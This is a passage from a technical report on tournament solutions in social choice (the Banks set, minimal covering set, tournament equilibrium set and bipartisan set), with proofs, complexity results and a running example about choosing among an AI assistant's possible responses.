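One remedy is to repeat the rule until the result stops changing. But the repeated rule is not monotonic, so an option can drop out of the result by becoming more popular. Here is an invented example with seven options.

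| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| p | q, t, u |
| q | r, s, u, v |
| r | p, s, t, v |
| s | p, u, v |
| t | q, s |
| u | r, t |
| v | p, t, u |

No option here covers another, so the repeated rule keeps all seven. Suppose some people now change their minds about s and v, so that v beats s, and nothing else changes. The options then drop out one at a time:

1. Option s now beats only p and u. Option v beats both of them as well as s, so v covers s.
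2. Without s, the only option t beats is q. Option p beats both t and q, so p covers t.
3. Without t, the only option u beats is r. Option q beats both u and r, so q covers u.
4. Without u, the only option v beats is p. Option r beats both v and p, so r covers v.

The final set is p, q and r, so v has lost its place by winning one more comparison. That win caused s to be removed, and each removal took away a win that some other option needed. Applying the rule only once is monotonic, because an extra win for v can only help it reach other options in two steps. The minimal covering set fixes the original defect and is still monotonic.

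### Competing definitions when options tie

When options can tie, "x beats everything that y beats" and "everything that beats x beats y" no longer mean the same thing. Three definitions are common. All require x to beat y, and they differ in what else they require:

- Gillies covering: everything that beats x also beats y.
- Bordes covering: x beats everything that y beats.
- McKelvey covering: both of these conditions hold.

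Suppose x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and all other pairs tie. Nothing beats x, so x covers y in Gillies's sense. But x does not cover y in Bordes's sense, because y beats z while x only ties with it. Option z covers w in Bordes's sense, because w beats nothing. It does not cover w in Gillies's sense, because y beats z but only ties with w. The Gillies uncovered set is therefore x, z and w, the Bordes uncovered set is x, y and z, and the McKelvey uncovered set contains all four options. Duggan gives an example with six options in which the Gillies and Bordes sets have no member in common.

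*Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists ten definitions. Miller acknowledges contributing to the confusion, because a typographical error in Miller's 1980 paper produced an unintended definition and the published correction left out the crucial symbols. Miller regards McKelvey's definition as the most authoritative, although several researchers who cite it use Gillies's. The choice of definition can matter a great deal. When a group divides a fixed sum of money by majority vote, McKelvey's and Gillies's definitions keep every Pareto-optimal division, while Bordes's keeps only those that give something to more than half of the group.

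Gary Cox argued in 1987 that in spatial voting, if exactly one point is unbeaten, the uncovered set contains only that point. Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello (2018) showed in *The Uncovered Set and the Core* that this is true for an odd number of voters, but that ties can make it false for an even number.

Ties are common when each person is assigned one house, because people are indifferent between assignments that give them the same house. The top cycle often includes almost every assignment, but the uncovered set is usually small. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt and colleagues calculated the uncovered set under the McKelvey, Bordes and Gillies definitions for every possible combination of five people's rankings, about nine million cases after merging equivalent ones. The most common size was two of the 120 possible assignments under each definition. In 1,000 random cases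 with seven people and 5,040 possible assignments, the most common size was still two under the McKelvey and Bordes definitions and was four under the Gillies definition.

The uncovered set also excludes some Pareto-optimal assignments. Letting people pick houses in turn always produces a Pareto-optimal assignment, but if the order is unlucky, early pickers may take houses that others wanted much more. The uncovered set can exclude such assignments.

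Finding uncovered assignments is harder than finding uncovered options on an ordinary menu. Ten people have more than 3.6 million possible assignments, so squaring the matrix is impractical. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast way to find even one uncovered assignment, or to check whether a given one is uncovered. One possible shortcut is to give as many people as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. With up to five people, every assignment found this way is uncovered under McKelvey's definition, but nobody has proved this for larger groups.

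## The Banks set

When a committee votes on proposals one after another and its members look ahead to later votes, the winner is always an uncovered option. But some uncovered options cannot win under any voting order. The Banks set contains exactly the options that can win under some order.

The Banks set can be defined without reference to voting orders. A group of options is *cycle-free* if we can rank its members so that each beats all those below it. Some cycle-free groups cannot take in another option and remain cycle-free. The Banks set consists of the top-ranked option from every such group. These groups can have different options at the top, so the set may contain more than one option.

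In the assistant example, a beats b and c, and b beats c, so these three form a cycle-free group with a at the top. Adding d would create the cycle a, b, d, and adding e would create the cycle b, c, e. Since the group can't be extended without a cycle, a is in the Banks set. By the same reasoning, b, c and d are in the set because they head the groups b, c, d; c, d, e; and d, a, e. Option e beats only b, so the largest group it can head is e and b. It is not in the set because a beats both and can be added above them. The Banks set is therefore a, b, c and d, the same as the uncovered set.

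An option x is in the Banks set exactly when it heads some cycle-free group and no single option beats every member of that group. This test is equivalent to the definition and often quicker to apply. An option that beat every member could go on top and displace x. If there is no such option, any option we add ends up below x. The test also shows that every member of the Banks set is uncovered, because each option outside x's group loses either to x or to another member, which x beats.

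### What voters who look ahead will choose

Under the *amendment procedure*, a committee votes on the first two options on its agenda, then on the winner against the third, and so on to the end. Legislatures in the English-speaking world commonly use this procedure.

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out which options can win when someone sets the agenda and every voter looks ahead. The model assumes an odd number of voters with strict rankings who can predict one another's votes. For any given agenda, a method that Shepsle and Weingast published in 1984 finds the winner by working backwards:

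1. Keep the last option on the agenda.
2. Move back through the agenda one option at a time, keeping an option only if it beats everything kept so far.
3. The last option kept is the winner.

Four agendas for the assistant produce four different winners.

| Agenda, first to last | Options kept, working backwards | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| e, d, a, b, c | c, b, a | a |
| e, a, b, c, d | d, c, b | b |
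| b, a, c, d, e | e, d, c | c |
| c, b, d, a, e | e, a, d | d |

No agenda makes e win. For e to be the last option kept, the method must have kept no other option except possibly b. But a beats both b and e, so the method would keep a as well.

The second agenda shows the reasoning behind the method. If the survey of positions (a) reached the final vote, it would lose to the verdict (d). Backing a against c therefore amounts to choosing d, and a majority prefers c to d, so keeping a at the earlier vote against b would lead to c. The first and second groups prefer a to b, but they also prefer b to c, so they vote for b. Option b then wins the remaining votes because it beats both c and d. If everyone had backed the option they preferred at each vote, d would have won.

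The same reasoning applies at every stage. The option that is ahead survives if it beats everything the method keeps from the rest of the agenda. Otherwise, the last option kept wins.

Banks's theorem follows from this. The options kept form a cycle-free group, since each beats all those kept before it. No other option beats the whole group, or the method would have kept it too. The winner is therefore in the Banks set. Conversely, an agenda-setter can make any member x of the Banks set win by ending the agenda with x's group, ranked from x down to its lowest member. The method then keeps the whole group and nothing else, since no other option beats every member.

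Banks also proved that the set has at least three members when there is no Condorcet winner. It cannot have just one, because some other option beats that member and would prevent it from winning if placed last on the agenda. Suppose instead that the only members were x and y, and that x beats y. Since y is uncovered, it beats some option z that beats x. If an agenda ends with z and then x, x cannot win because it loses to z, and y cannot win because it loses to x. A third option must then win.

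The agenda-setter often has less freedom because the status quo must come last. Only options that beat the status quo can then replace it.

| Status quo, voted on last | Options that beat it | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c or d |

If the status quo is that the assistant declines (c), voters who look ahead will replace it with the survey of positions (a), whatever the order of the other options. The agenda-setter can change the outcome only when the status quo is e.

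### An uncovered option that no agenda can elect

With seven options, the Banks set can be strictly smaller than the uncovered set.

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 1, 6 |
| 6 | 2, 7 |
| 7 | 3, 5 |

Option 4 loses to 1, 2 and 3, but it is uncovered because it beats 5, 6 and 7, which beat 1, 2 and 3 respectively. To be in the Banks set, 4 would have to head a cycle-free group that includes 5, 6 and 7. But 5 beats 6, 6 beats 7, and 7 beats 5, so the group must leave out at least one of them. Without 5, option 1 beats everything in the group. Without 6, option 2 does, and without 7, option 3 does. Option 4 is therefore outside the Banks set, which consists of 1, 2 and 3.

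An option is in the uncovered set if, for each rival, it either beats that rival or beats another option that does. The Banks set also requires that these intermediate options can be ranked without a cycle. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) defines both sets in terms of groups. For the uncovered set, a group needs only one member that beats all the others, and the rest may form cycles. Under this definition, option 4 can head a group with 5, 6 and 7.

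Whether 4 can win depends on comparisons that do not involve it. If 5 beat 7 instead of losing to it, then 4, 5, 6 and 7 would form a cycle-free group and no option would beat all of them, so 4 would join the Banks set. Banks gave a similar example with nine options, in which reversing one such comparison brings an option into the Banks set but leaves the uncovered set unchanged. Banks argued that examining whole groups is worth the extra work because these small differences affect which options can win.

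We can sometimes avoid that work, because Banks proved that the Banks set always lies inside the top cycle of the uncovered set and equals it when that top cycle has at most four members. In the seven-option example, 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and each beats 4, so the Banks set is 1, 2 and 3. The assistant's uncovered options a, b, c and d form one cycle of four, so all four are in the Banks set.

### Easy to find a member, hard to test an option

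Woeginger (2003, *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*) proved that deciding whether a particular option belongs to the Banks set is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed group headed by that option is suitable. But nobody knows how to find such a group, or rule one out, with a method that stays fast as the number of options grows. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that researchers believe have none.

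Finding some member of the Banks set is easy, however. Hudry (2004), in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"*, observed that it takes time proportional to the size of the table of results. A computer can go through the options in any order, keeping each one that beats all those already kept. The last one kept is a member, just as it is the winner when we work backwards through an agenda. Finding an order that produces a particular option is hard, because there may be exponentially many groups to consider.

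Woeginger's proof started from the problem of colouring a network with three colours. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2007), in *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard*, gave a simpler proof that starts from logical formulas. A formula here is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three entries. The question is whether we can make p, q, r and so on true or false so that every clause has at least one true entry. This problem, *satisfiability*, is NP-complete. The proof turns any such formula into a tournament with one special option, the target:

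- Each clause becomes a trio of options, one for each entry. The trios stand in a row, with a single separator between each trio and the next.
- The target beats every entry and every separator.
- Each trio and each separator has its own challenger. A challenger beats the target and everything in the row except its own trio or separator.
- Options earlier in the row beat later ones, except when two entries contradict each other. A later "not p" beats an earlier "p", and a later "p" beats an earlier "not p".

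The target is in the Banks set exactly when the formula has a solution. Suppose the target beats every other member of a cycle-free group, and no option beats every member of that group. Every challenger then loses to some member, so the group contains at least one entry from each trio and all the separators. It cannot contain both an earlier "p" and a later "not p", because "p" beats a separator between them, that separator beats "not p", and "not p" beats "p", which is a cycle. So no two entries in the group contradict each other, and making them all true solves the formula.

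Conversely, if the formula has a solution, that solution makes at least one entry in each clause true. The target, one true entry from each trio, and all the separators then form a cycle-free group. Every challenger loses to some member of this group, so the target is in the Banks set. The construction uses only 6m − 1 options for a formula with m clauses, so a fast test for membership in the Banks set would also give a fast test for satisfiability.

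These proofs rely on McGarvey's theorem, which may require many voters when there are many options, so the problem could have been easier for small committees. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) showed in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that it is already hard with five voters. They adapted the construction and split its wins into three parts. Two voters can produce the first part, two more the second, and one the third. This result matters when a few sources rank very many options, for example when software combines the results of several search engines.

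It is hard to determine how secure an option's place in the Banks set is. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) shows that finding the smallest number of majority results whose reversal would remove the option is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. These difficulties don't matter when there are few options. Twelve options have only 4,096 possible groups, which a computer can check almost instantly. The difficulty would matter if we had to choose among thousands of options and explain why each rejected one failed.

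### Why accept an option because it could win?

Banks's theorem describes which outcomes an agenda-setter can obtain, but being obtainable doesn't make an outcome good. Option b, asking a question, wins only when option d, the verdict, is voted on last. Someone who wants b could get it by making d the default, without changing anyone's mind about either option, so the winner depends on the agenda as well as the public's preferences.

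Losing under every amendment agenda is also a weak reason to reject an option, because the option might win under another procedure. Under the *successive procedure*, common in continental European parliaments, members vote on each option in turn until they accept one. With the order e, b, d, a, c, voters who look ahead would accept e at once, because rejecting it would lead to b, and a majority prefers e to b. Miller showed in 1977 that this procedure can produce any member of the top cycle. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that real agendas, notably in the US Congress, often do not follow the amendment procedure. Agendas have more influence on the outcome when the full range of common parliamentary agendas is allowed, even if everyone votes strategically.

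The Banks set can also arise without a powerful chair. *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) describes a committee that votes honestly and improves its decision step by step. It accepts a new proposal only if majorities prefer it to the current decision and to every earlier one. The possible final decisions are exactly the Banks set. The committee runs the backward method forwards, using memory of past decisions instead of foresight.

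Suppose this committee has moved from d to c and then to b, and someone proposes a. A majority prefers a to b, but opponents can object that a is worse than d, which the committee has already improved on. This sensible objection stops the committee from cycling.

But the committee has to make each comparison separately. Only the first group prefers b to both c and d, so b would have failed if members had supported it only when they preferred it to every earlier decision. Miller and colleagues do not explain why individual members would follow the necessary rule. They also report an objection from Thomas Schwartz, who would compare a new proposal with everything the committee has considered, including rejected proposals, which leads to the top cycle instead. They reply that past decisions may deserve more weight than rejected proposals, especially if the committee put those decisions into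 practice.

Miller and colleagues get the same result when the members build the agenda themselves and vote on the newest proposals first. Nobody gains from proposing an option that the backward method would discard, since it cannot change the outcome. If an option beats everything the method has kept so far, a majority gains from proposing it. The agenda therefore grows until no such option is left, and the winner is in the Banks set. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton also found that amendment voting leads to the Banks set when the agenda results from strategic choices. These results strengthen the case for the Banks set as a prediction, but a group that uses another procedure still needs a different reason to adopt the Banks set.

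### A justification without agendas

Brandt proved that the Banks set is the most selective tournament solution that satisfies *strong retentiveness*. A rule satisfies this condition if, for every option y, everything it chooses from the options that beat y is also among its choices from the full set. The condition has some appeal, because the best of the options that beat y seem to deserve a place among the acceptable ones.

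Any such rule must choose every member x of the Banks set. To prove this, take a complete cycle-free group with x at the top. Restrict the menu to the options that beat one of the other members, then to those that also beat a second member, and so on. At the end only x is left, because any other option that beat all these members could be added to the group. The rule must choose x from this menu of one, and strong retentiveness then implies that it also chooses x from each earlier menu, including the full one.

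The Banks set itself meets the condition. Suppose x is in the Banks set of the options that beat y, because of a group that none of those options beats in full. We can add y at the bottom of that group. Any option that beat the whole enlarged group would beat y, so it would be one of those options, and it would also beat the whole original group, which is impossible. So x is also in the Banks set of the full menu.

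For the assistant, the options that beat e are a, c and d. They form a cycle, so every tournament solution chooses all three from that menu, and strong retentiveness then requires all three on the full menu. The options that beat d are b and c. Only b beats c on that menu, so strong retentiveness requires b there and therefore on the full menu, but it does not require e.

This argument gives e a surprising amount of influence. Option c loses to both a and b and qualifies only because it belongs to a cycle among the options that beat e. Someone who doubts that such a cycle really supports c on the full menu can reject strong retentiveness for the same reason they might reject expansion, the condition behind the uncovered set.

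The Banks set does well on most of the other tests. It never includes a Pareto-dominated option, because it lies inside the uncovered set. It is composition-consistent, and it is monotonic because an extra win for x leaves x's group intact and gives no rival a new win. In 2016 it was still an open question whether people could ever gain by misreporting their preferences to this rule. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that, for some majority preferences, the two sets have no option in common.

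But the Banks set fails the stability test in the same way as the uncovered set, because c is no longer chosen if we remove the rejected option e.

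## The minimal covering set and the attempts to refine it

The uncovered set and the Banks set let the assistant decline (c) only because pointing to sources (e) is also an option, even though both rules reject e. The minimal covering set avoids this dependence by comparing each rejected option only with the options that survive.

A non-empty set of options is a *covering set* if, whenever we add one outside option to it, some member covers that option within the enlarged set. The *minimal covering set*, which Bhaskar Dutta proposed in 1988, is the smallest covering set.

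For the assistant, a, b and d form a covering set. If we add c, b covers it, because b beats both c and d, the only member that c beats. If we add e, a covers it, because a beats both e and b, the only member that e beats.

A covering set here needs at least three members, because each of the five options loses to another. If the set contains only x, some outsider z beats x, so x cannot cover z. Adding an option y that x beats does not help, because y would have to beat x to cover z.

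The assistant may therefore survey the positions, ask a question or give a verdict, but it may no longer decline. No stable tournament solution can return only one or two of these three options, because it would then have to make the same choice after the developers withdrew c and e. The remaining options, a, b and d, form a cycle, and every tournament solution returns all three options in such a cycle.

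### Which comparisons count

Someone who wants the assistant to decline can point out that c, unlike b, beats e. This advantage doesn't count under the minimal covering set because e is unacceptable anyway. That disadvantages the third group, whose two favourites, c and e, are both eliminated. Their best surviving option is b, which they rank third.

The rule passes all four tests from the start of this report. It is composition-consistent, and it chooses only from the uncovered set, so it never returns a Pareto-dominated option.

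The minimal covering set is also stable, meaning that it does not change when rejected options are withdrawn. After the withdrawal, the old choice set is still a covering set, so the new choice set lies inside it. If the new set were smaller, it would also have been a covering set on the original menu, because every option outside the old set had a coverer in the old set. That coverer either belongs to the new set or has a coverer there, which then covers the outside option too. But the old set was the smallest covering set, so this is impossible.

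To see that the rule is monotonic, suppose that x belonged to the minimal covering set, won one more comparison and dropped out. There would then be a covering set without x. Taking the extra win away would only weaken x, so this set would still cover it and must have been a covering set before the change. This is a contradiction, because the minimal covering set contained x then and, as shown below, lies inside every other covering set.

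In the earlier seven-option example, the repeated uncovered set dropped v when v gained a win over s. The minimal covering set is p, q and r both before and after that change, so v was not in it to begin with. When each outsider is added to these three on its own, r covers s and v, p covers t, and q covers u.

This example also shows a weakness in the argument for the rule. On the full menu, r does not cover s because s beats u and u beats r. Similarly, t prevents q from covering u, and s prevents p from covering t. If the group accepts s, t and u together, each keeps another from being covered, but if it rejects all three, each is covered when added back alone. Both decisions are consistent, and the rule excludes the three options only because it selects the smaller set. A defender can reply that p, q and r belong to every covering set, while s, t and u depend on one another's acceptance.

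### Why there is only one smallest covering set

Dutta proved by induction that two covering sets always overlap. A counting argument also proves this. Suppose X and Y share no options, every option in Y has a coverer in X when we add it to X, and every option in X has a coverer in Y when we add it to Y. We then choose one coverer for each option.

If an option is not the chosen coverer of any other option, we can drop it, and the remaining options keep their chosen coverers. Once we have dropped all such options, every remaining option is a chosen coverer. Each set then has at least as many members as the other, so both have the same number, n, and each option is the chosen coverer of exactly one option in the other set.

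An option in Y beats no more members of X than the option that covers it does. Y therefore has at most as many wins over X as there are wins within X, which is n(n − 1)/2. The same limit applies to X's wins over Y. Together, these limits allow at most n(n − 1) comparisons between the two sets, but there are n², a contradiction.

We still have to show that the overlap of two covering sets X and Y is a covering set. Suppose it is not. Then there is some outsider o that no member of the overlap covers. Let Q be the members of the overlap that o beats. Take the members of X that beat everything in Q, and the members of Y that do the same.

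- These two groups have no option in common. A shared option would belong to the overlap. If it beat o, it would cover o, and if it lost to o, it would be in Q and would have to beat itself.
- Each group covers the other's members. An option in the second group lies outside X, so it has a coverer in X. That coverer also beats everything in Q, so it belongs to the first group. The same reasoning works in the other direction.
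- Neither group is empty. Option o is missing from X or Y, say X. Its coverer in X belongs to the first group, and the coverer of that option in Y belongs to the second.

The counting argument has already ruled out two such groups, so the overlap of any two covering sets is also a covering set. The overlap of all covering sets is therefore the smallest covering set.

### Dutta's characterization and a fast algorithm

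Dutta also characterized the rule by its properties. In the form that Brandt gives, the minimal covering set is the most selective tournament solution that meets two conditions:

- Withdrawing rejected options never changes the choice.
- If the rule rejects exactly one option from a menu, another option on that menu covers it.

Suppose a rule meets both conditions. If one rejected option is added back to the choice set, the first condition implies that the rule again rejects only that option, and the second implies that some member of the choice set covers it. This holds for every rejected option, so the choice set is a covering set and contains the smallest one. The second condition limits how selective the rule can be, because it allows the rule to reject a single option only if that option is covered.

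Finding the set by brute force would mean testing up to 2ⁿ subsets of n options. Starting with the whole menu and removing covered options can stop too early, as it does in the seven-option example. In 2008 Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer found a fast algorithm that builds the set from the inside:

1. Start with the bipartisan set, which is quick to compute and always lies inside the minimal covering set.
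2. Find every outsider that no member would cover if we added it.
3. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, compute the bipartisan set of those outsiders alone, add it, and return to step 2.

Brandt and Fischer proved that every option added in this way belongs to the minimal covering set. When the algorithm stops, its set is a covering set contained in the minimal covering set, so the two are equal. The algorithm takes at most n rounds. For the assistant, it starts with a, b and d and stops immediately.

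### A recipe for stable rules

Brandt generalized Dutta's idea to any starting rule. The new rule returns the smallest set of options such that, if any one outside option is added, the starting rule does not choose that option from the enlarged set.

If the starting rule rejects only an option that loses to all the others, each outsider must lose to every member, and the result is the top cycle. If the starting rule is the uncovered set, the result is the minimal covering set. The underlying idea, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on coalitions, is that an objection to an option matters only if it comes from an option that is itself acceptable.

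The recipe works only if each menu has a unique smallest qualifying set. Brandt showed that, for a large family of starting rules that includes the uncovered set and the Banks set, every menu has one exactly when no menu has two qualifying sets with no option in common. The new rule is then stable, and it is also monotonic or composition-consistent if the starting rule is.

Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that every stable rule can be built this way from a starting rule that never rejects more than one option. Choosing a stable rule therefore only requires deciding when a group may reject a single option, which determines the rest of the rule.

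### Two stricter proposals

When there are many options and a coin toss decides each comparison, the minimal covering set almost always contains all of them. Two proposed refinements were meant to select fewer options while keeping its good properties.

The *minimal extending set* comes from applying Brandt's method to the Banks set. A set is an *extending set* if, when any single outsider is added to it, that outsider is not in the Banks set of the enlarged menu. In other words, whenever an outsider heads a cycle-free group whose other members all come from the set, some member of the set beats everyone in the group.

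Thomas Schwartz had proposed the *tournament equilibrium set* in 1990, motivated by a process of repeated renegotiation. The idea is that losing to a weak option should count for less than losing to a strong one. To determine which defeats of an option y count, one applies the rule itself to the options that beat y. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, call the options selected this way the *serious challengers* of y. The definition is not circular, because the options that beat y always form a smaller menu.

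| Option | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d |

A non-empty set is *retentive* if it contains every serious challenger of each of its members. The tournament equilibrium set is the union of all minimal retentive sets, which are those that contain no smaller retentive set. In the assistant's case, the only serious challenger of a is d, that of d is b, and that of b is a, so a retentive set that contains any of these three options must contain them all. A retentive set that contains c or e must also contain a, so the only minimal retentive set is {a, b, d}.

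The minimal extending set is also a, b and d, so neither proposal narrows the assistant's choice further. Both proposals can differ from the minimal covering set on larger menus. Brandt gives a ten-option example in which the minimal covering set keeps all ten and the minimal extending set drops one.

### Schwartz's conjecture and its refutation

Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. Later work by Laffond, Laslier, Le Breton and Houy showed that the tournament equilibrium set is monotonic if and only if the conjecture is true, and that the same holds for several other standard properties. Brandt made a similar conjecture about extending sets and showed that it follows from Schwartz's. If Schwartz were right, the tournament equilibrium set would lie inside the minimal extending set, which would lie inside the minimal covering set.

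Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues proved in *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (2011; journal version 2013) that both conjectures are false. A computer search had found no counterexample among all tournaments with up to 12 options, or among billions of random ones with up to 50.

Their proof divides the options into two camps. For every cycle-free group within one camp, some option in the other camp beats the whole group. Joining two copies of such a tournament in the right way produces two retentive sets with no option in common. The construction of the camps has three steps:

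1. Give the first camp 32,768 options, with no cycle-free group of more than 30. If coin tosses decide the comparisons, the expected number of groups of 31 is less than one, so at least one outcome has none.
2. For each cycle-free group in the first camp, put one option in the second camp that beats exactly that group and loses to the rest of the first camp.
3. Arrange the comparisons within the second camp so that no cycle-free group has more than 900 members. The coin-toss argument shows that this is possible too.

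Every cycle-free group in the first camp now loses to the option made for it. A cycle-free group in the second camp has at most 900 members, and each beats at most 30 options in the first camp. Together they beat at most 27,000 of the first camp's 32,768 options, so the thousands that remain beat every member of the group. The proof shows that such a tournament exists, with about 10¹³⁶ options, but doesn't identify one.

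Brandt and Seedig (2013) soon followed with a far smaller counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture. *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* lists every comparison among 24 options that form two retentive sets of 12.

The 2020 paper on stable rules explains how this example works. A computer search found a tournament with 13 options in which the tournament equilibrium set rejects only the thirteenth. If we reverse all the comparisons involving that option, the rule still rejects only that option. The 24-option tournament consists of two copies of the other twelve. Each option in one copy compares with the options in the other copy as the thirteenth option did with the twelve, either before or after the reversal.

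If we add any single option from the second copy to the first, the rule therefore returns exactly the first copy. Together, these menus contain all 24 options, so a stable rule would also have to return exactly the first copy from the full set. By the same argument, it would have to return exactly the second copy, which is impossible.

### What remains open

The 24-option tournament does not refute Brandt's conjecture about extending sets, and nobody has constructed one that does. *Minimal Extending Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig, 2014) uses the existence of the enormous counterexample to show that the minimal extending set is neither monotonic nor stable. It also proves that the set always lies inside the Banks set, as Schwartz had proved for the tournament equilibrium set.

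*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) lists two questions about containment that remained open after the conjectures were refuted: whether the tournament equilibrium set always lies inside the minimal extending set, and whether the minimal extending set always lies inside the minimal covering set.

The second question is open only for menus with several minimal extending sets. Every covering set is an extending set, because the Banks set never includes a covered option. The minimal covering set therefore contains at least one minimal extending set, so the containment holds if there is only one. When there are several, the rule returns all of them, and some might include options outside the minimal covering set.

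### Do the counterexamples matter in practice?

Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig argue that the minimal extending set has the desired properties "for all practical purposes", since nobody has seen a tournament in which it lacks them. They treat this as a criticism of judging rules by formal conditions at all. *Minimal extending sets in tournaments* (2017), the later journal article, reports that the properties hold for all tournaments with up to 12 options and for every random tournament tested.

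The argument is convincing for small menus because it rests on proof. Dickey and Terzoglou report that Schwartz's conjecture holds for up to 14 options, so the tournament equilibrium set has the properties that depend on the conjecture on all menus of that size. They also prove that there is only one minimal retentive set whenever some option loses to at most four others, which is always true with ten or fewer options.

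Random searches are weaker evidence for larger menus. The search that covered billions of tournaments with up to 50 options found no counterexample, although one exists with 24. This shows that counterexamples are rare when coin tosses decide the comparisons, but real menus are not random and may contain many related options. A group that wants to be certain that withdrawing a rejected option will never change the result can use the minimal covering set, which guarantees this for menus of any size.

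A more practical obstacle is that these sets are hard to compute. Deciding whether an option belongs to the minimal extending set is NP-hard. For the tournament equilibrium set, Dickey and Terzoglou proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Unlike membership in the Banks set, membership in the tournament equilibrium set probably has no short proof that can be checked quickly.

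This difficulty comes from the recursion, since testing each option requires the rule's choices from many smaller menus. It is unrelated to the failure of Schwartz's conjecture, because in the hard cases that Dickey and Terzoglou constructed, the menu and all its submenus have only one minimal retentive set. One member of the menu's minimal retentive set is easy to find in these cases, but whether one is easy to find in every tournament remains open.

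A compromise is to stop the recursion early. When the serious challengers are chosen with the rule that returns every option, the minimal retentive sets give the top cycle. Using the top cycle to choose the challengers gives a second, stricter rule, and so on. With n options, this process reaches the tournament equilibrium set within n/2 rounds, whatever the starting rule.

*Minimal retentive sets in tournaments* studies which good properties survive each round and obtains a series of rules that are fast to compute. The second rule is monotonic and stable, and for the assistant it already returns a, b and d. But it is not composition-consistent, so a group that wants full protection against near-duplicates has a reason to prefer the minimal covering set.

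## The bipartisan set and maximal lotteries

The minimal covering set rejects an option only if a single survivor covers it. The bipartisan set also rejects an option that loses on average to a weighted mixture of the survivors. Both rules return a, b and d for the assistant, but on some menus the bipartisan set is smaller.

### A game between two parties

The rule comes from a game between two parties. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, like much earlier work, treats this game as a model of electoral competition. Each party names an option without knowing the other's choice. If one party's option beats the other's, that party gains a point and the other loses one. If both name the same option, neither scores.

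When there is a Condorcet winner, both parties should name it. Otherwise, a party that is sure to name a particular option will lose to an opponent who anticipates it, so each party does better by choosing unpredictably. A *mixed strategy*, or mixture, gives each option a probability. It is optimal if its average score is at least zero whatever the opponent names. The *bipartisan set* contains the options that have a positive probability in the optimal mixture. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton introduced this set in 1993.

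In the assistant example, the optimal mixture assigns probability one third to each of a, b and d. The table shows a party's score for each option it might name.

| Opponent names | Party names a | Party names b | Party names d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| b | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| d | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |

Options a, b and d break even against the mixture, while c and e each lose to it by one third of a point on average.

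On larger menus, a computer can find the mixture by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Each option the opponent might name adds one inequality. The method is fast even with many options.

### Why there is exactly one optimal mixture

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that an optimal mixture always exists. In any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player can guarantee an average score that the second can keep them from exceeding. The majority game is the same for both parties, so this score is zero.

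Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, and independently David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan, proved that a tournament has only one optimal mixture. This mixture always uses an odd number of options. Both facts follow from an argument about odd and even numbers.

Any two optimal mixtures tie against each other, because an optimal mixture never scores below zero against any option. Each therefore scores exactly zero against every option the other includes and, by the same reasoning, against every option it includes itself. So for each of these options, the options that beat it have the same total weight as the options it beats.

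The equations contain only whole numbers, so we can look for such balanced weights in whole numbers. We take any that are not all zero and divide out any common factor.

1. For each option, the options that beat it and the options it beats have equal total weights, so the weights of all the other options add up to an even number.
2. Each option's own weight is therefore odd if the grand total is odd, and even if the grand total is even. The weights cannot all be even, because we divided out common factors, so they are all odd and so is their total.
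3. Odd numbers can add up to an odd total only if there is an odd number of them.

If there were two optimal mixtures, we could subtract a multiple of one from the other to make some, but not all, of the weights zero. The resulting weights would still balance, but this contradicts the second step because zero is even.

The same argument shows that every option outside the bipartisan set loses to the mixture rather than tying with it. The mixture's total weight is odd, so it cannot divide equally between the options that beat that option and those that lose to it.

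Zeng and You (2024), in *On determinants of tournaments and D_k*, state that the matrix with 1 for each win and −1 for each loss has determinant zero when the number of options is odd, and the square of an odd number when it is even. Therefore, no lottery over an even number of options can have equal chances of winning and losing against each of them. The restriction to odd numbers depends on the two players having the same options and the same payoffs. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, contrasts these symmetric games with matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Each player's only optimal strategy in matching pennies uses both sides of the coin.

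### Stricter than the minimal covering set

The bipartisan set lies inside every covering set. Suppose a player uses the optimal mixture for the members of a covering set alone, and the opponent names an outsider o. Some member x covers o when we add o to the set. Any member that loses to o also loses to x, so the mixture scores at least as well against o as against x, and it scores at least zero against x because x is a member. The mixture is therefore optimal on the full menu too. Since the optimal mixture is unique, the bipartisan set contains only members of the covering set.

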